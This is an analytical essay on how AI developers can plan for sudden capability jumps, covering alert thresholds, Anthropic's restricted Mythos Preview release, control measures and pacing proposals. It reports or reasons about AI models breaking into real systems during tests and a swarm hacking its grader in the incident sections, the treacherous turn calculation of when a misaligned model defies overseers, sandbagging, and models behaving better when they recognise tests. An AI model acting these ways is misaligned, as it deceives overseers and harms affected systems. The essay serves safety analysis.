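Suppose a developer tests its models for a dangerous ability every six months. Scores normally rise by one point a month, and a score of 100 means a model is dangerous. The developer sets its alert threshold at 94 to leave room for six months of normal progress. A model that scores just under 94 doesn't trigger the alert, but at the usual rate its successor will still score just under 100 at the next test.

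The table compares this with two other cases. In the first, progress runs at twice the old rate, which is METR's estimate for Anthropic. In the second, a model is seven points above trend, which matches Epoch AI's central estimate of Mythos Preview's lead in cybersecurity.

| Progress after the test | Points gained by the next test | Highest score at the next test | When a model could reach 100 |
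|---|---|---|---|
| Old rate | 6 | just under 100 | at about the next test |
| Twice the old rate | 12 | just under 106 | after about 3 months |
| Old rate, plus a model 7 points above trend | 13 | just under 107 | as soon as that model appears |
| Twice the old rate, plus the same lead | 19 | just under 113 | as soon as that model appears |

Faster progress and a jump need different remedies. If the rate of progress doubles, the developer can make the six-point margin sufficient again by testing every three months. More frequent testing doesn't help with a jump, because there is no intermediate model to test. The developer would need a 13-point margin to cover a jump on the original schedule. It would then have to start preparing for every dangerous ability more than a year before it expected to need the safeguards, and some of that work would probably be wasted.

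This is the worst case, in which the last model only just missed the alert. If that model had scored 80, its successor would score 93 at the next test, even with the jump. Most jumps of this size would therefore happen at a safe distance from any particular threshold, though this is less reassuring if models are approaching several thresholds at the same time.

The example also assumes that the developer tests only every six months. If it tests every new model before anyone uses it, it will find the dangerous ability in time, and the remaining problem is preparing safeguards. If these take six months to build and the developer starts when the alert goes off, then at the old rate they are ready just as a model needs them. At twice the old rate, the developer has to hold the model back for three months. If a jump carries a model past both 94 and 100, the developer has to hold it back for the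 full six months.

An unexpected jump leads to an unsafe release only if the developer won't delay the release. Delay hurts a developer when competitors are close behind, so companies would much rather have advance warning of a jump. Staff may also use a model long before its release. Google requires its safeguards against misuse only for external release, but it also requires safeguards for high-risk internal use of models that reach its thresholds for automating AI research.

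### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

Anthropic faced something like this choice with Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability was well ahead of trend. Six weeks after its staff first had an early version, the company offered the model only to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. A model of this class became available to the general public nine weeks later. Anthropic also published an analysis of the risk that the model might tamper with the company's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research.

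This is arguably step-by-step planning working as intended. Opus 4.6 had already shown weaker forms of the same skills, and Anthropic recognised the danger before release, gave defenders a head start, and delayed a product it could have sold. The next step was also smaller. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic called Model 2, the internal successor to Mythos Preview, a noticeable improvement but a less significant leap than Mythos Preview.

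The case for calling it a surprise is also good. The model was about five months ahead of the company's own trend, so extrapolation had failed. The restriction also didn't follow from a threshold set in advance, because the thresholds in Anthropic's policy cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned systems, and automated research, but not hacking. Anthropic's managers used their judgment, and managers with less money or a closer rival might have decided differently. Nine weeks is also short compared with a lead of about seven months in cybersecurity, and organisations outside the programme got no early access.

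Step-by-step planning involves forecasting the next model and reacting to the one that arrives. With Mythos Preview, the forecast failed but the reaction went fairly well. That is encouraging for jumps of this size, as long as the developer has time to react before the model does any harm. It is little evidence of how well a developer would handle a jump several times larger, or a model that could do serious damage during internal use.

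### Smooth progress, sudden behaviour

In *On Google's Safety Plan*, Mowshowitz accepts that a company should mostly plan for roughly continuous progress, but he objects to having no developed plan for abrupt jumps. If a Google DeepMind experiment suddenly produced a vastly more capable system, someone would have to raise the alarm. He wants the company to decide beforehand who can do that, who must, and what happens next, because there would be little time and strong pressure to carry on.

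He regards GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as fairly discontinuous already, at least from the outside, and expects more jumps once AI systems are improving their successors. The first reasoning models and Mythos Preview have since strengthened the case for his practical advice. Both were nowhere near the single leap he describes, but they show that a company's expectations can be wrong by months. An emergency plan would take little work compared with designing every safeguard for arbitrarily powerful systems.

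His other objection would hold even if capabilities rose smoothly. New strategies become worthwhile once a system is good enough to carry them out, so its behaviour may change abruptly at that point, and a risk that has grown gradually for years can materialise all at once.

The most serious version concerns a system whose goals conflict with its developers' goals. Such a system does better by cooperating while it would probably lose a conflict with them, but has a reason to stop cooperating once it would probably win. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this the "treacherous turn".

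Suppose cooperating is worth 1 to the system, successful defiance is worth 10, and failed defiance costs it 5. If defiance succeeds with probability p, its expected value is

10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5.

This exceeds 1 when p is above 40%. If p rises from 35% in one model to 45% in the next, a modest gain in capability has switched the system's best choice from full cooperation to defiance. The earlier models' good behaviour was no evidence about what the new one would do, because an aligned system would have behaved the same way.

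The argument is strongest for a system that has stable goals, conceals them well and judges its chances accurately. A less accurate system would give some warning. Suppose the errors in its estimates of p follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. When its true chance of success is 25%, it will overestimate that chance by enough to defy its overseers about 7% of the time. A developer running thousands of copies would then see many failed attempts. The argument therefore depends on whether systems become good at judging when defiance would succeed before they become able to succeed. If they do, there may be no intermediate stage that gives developers useful warning.

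### The defence: assume the model may be misaligned

Shah and colleagues have a good reply, because their plan has two lines of defence. The first is to train the model to pursue the goals its developers intend. In case that has failed, the second is to treat the model as an untrusted insider, limit what it can reach and monitor what it does. The second line requires the developer to know whether the model is capable of getting past the controls, but it doesn't require bad behaviour to appear gradually. A developer that assumes the worst about a model's intentions therefore needs only capabilities to be continuous, which is all that the premise asserts.

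They also argue that methods with stronger theoretical guarantees might not be ready in time, whereas theirs fit into current AI development and can improve as models do. They say that severe harms call for precautions before the evidence is clear, and they use continuity to decide which precautions to prepare first. They consider longer-term research worthwhile too, though most of it is outside their plan. Mowshowitz thinks Google is well placed to do more of it, because even expected, continuous progress can be very fast.

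The defence is reasonable, but it depends heavily on measuring how well a model can evade controls. A model could deliberately do badly on that test, which is known as sandbagging. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, depends on the same kind of measurement. Its first main claim about misalignment is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and its first listed limitation is that these capabilities might be stronger than the company believes.

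### Whether alignment failures give warning

The same report also relies on a second kind of continuity, in what models are inclined to do. Anthropic cites its experience with earlier models as one reason for thinking that its newest models have no severe hidden misalignment. Smooth benchmark scores don't directly support that extrapolation, and Anthropic concedes that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". Three METR researchers examined this part of Anthropic's analysis in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they worked only from the company's internal version of the report, without access to the underlying data.

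Some failures in 2026 did follow from milder ones. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were running without their usual safeguards, and an outside partner's test environment had mistakenly connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both model faults in earlier system cards. This supports the hope that alignment failures first appear in a mild form, but also shows that a developer can recognise a fault without having fixed it.

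Warnings can also go unnoticed. Anthropic found the three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but that search missed some tests in which models had internet access. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a fourth incident, which the company found in August. It dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged, and found no further cases as serious. The January incident was a useful warning three months before the release of Mythos Preview, but nobody saw it until four months after the release.

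The same fault can become much more dangerous as a model's capability grows. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident in which a swarm of agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading their work. The incident involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and caused minimal economic damage. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could build a persistent network of hijacked computers across the internet. The forecast may be wrong, but it depends only on capability continuing to rise. If it is right, companies have a year at most to fix a fault they already know about.

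### Models that recognise tests

Early warning becomes less reliable if models can tell when they are being tested, because a model that recognises a test might behave better in it than in real use. Anthropic's August report lists the possibility that awareness of being tested is more widespread among models than the company believes.

With invented numbers, the effect on a trend looks like this:

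| | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves when it takes the situation to be real | 2% | 4% |
| Recognises a test and then behaves well | 50% | 90% |
| Misbehaviour the tester sees | 1% | 0.4% |

The real problem has doubled, but the measured rate has fallen by 60%. A developer that extrapolated from these results would conclude that its methods were working. More tests of the same kind would make the measured rate more precise without correcting the error. The developer would need tests that models can't distinguish from ordinary work, or evidence from actual use.

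A model can also mistake real systems for a simulation. In the four incidents, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but its actions reached real systems. Training a model to behave well only when it thinks the consequences are real would not have helped.

Capability tests are less vulnerable than behavioural tests to models recognising that they are being tested, because recognising a test does not give a model the ability to pass it. A model can hide an ability only by deliberately underperforming, which is called sandbagging. If sandbagging is rare, developers for now have better grounds for extrapolating what models can do than how they will behave.

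### Slowing down to keep a margin

Another way to preserve a margin is to slow progress. Amodei thinks this would have achieved little in 2023, when models couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them would have taught researchers little about alignment. Today's models show many of the relevant faults, and he thinks an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk.

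This supports learning from intermediate systems, as Google DeepMind's plan proposes. But it also implies that smooth progress over many years may include only a short period when systems are advanced enough for researchers to learn about the worst failures and still weak enough to study safely. If AI-assisted research speeds up progress, it shortens that period.

In November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. It will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. The company has paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of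 advanced AI models to improve safety*.

At twice the old rate of progress, the six-month margin in the worked example lasts three months. A six-week delay would extend it to about four and a half months. Amodei calls such a delay a substantial sacrifice, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The 14-day wait is far less significant. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers it hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would come between the start of runaway self-improvement and extreme levels of capability, so the waits would total 12 weeks. Anthropic presents the wait as an experiment and a first small step, so its length may matter less than whether the company extends it when a model looks dangerous.

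In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that safeguards in practice solve most of the problems with today's systems, leaving aside their economic and social effects. He doubts that good engineering and moderate caution will be enough for much more powerful systems, and he still considers Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate.

A company that slows down alone also delays only its own models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, therefore proposes legislation that would include speed limits on self-improvement, outside testing, and evaluators embedded in each company. Under such limits, a developer would lose less ground to competitors by waiting, so it could more easily hold back a model that was ready before its safeguards.
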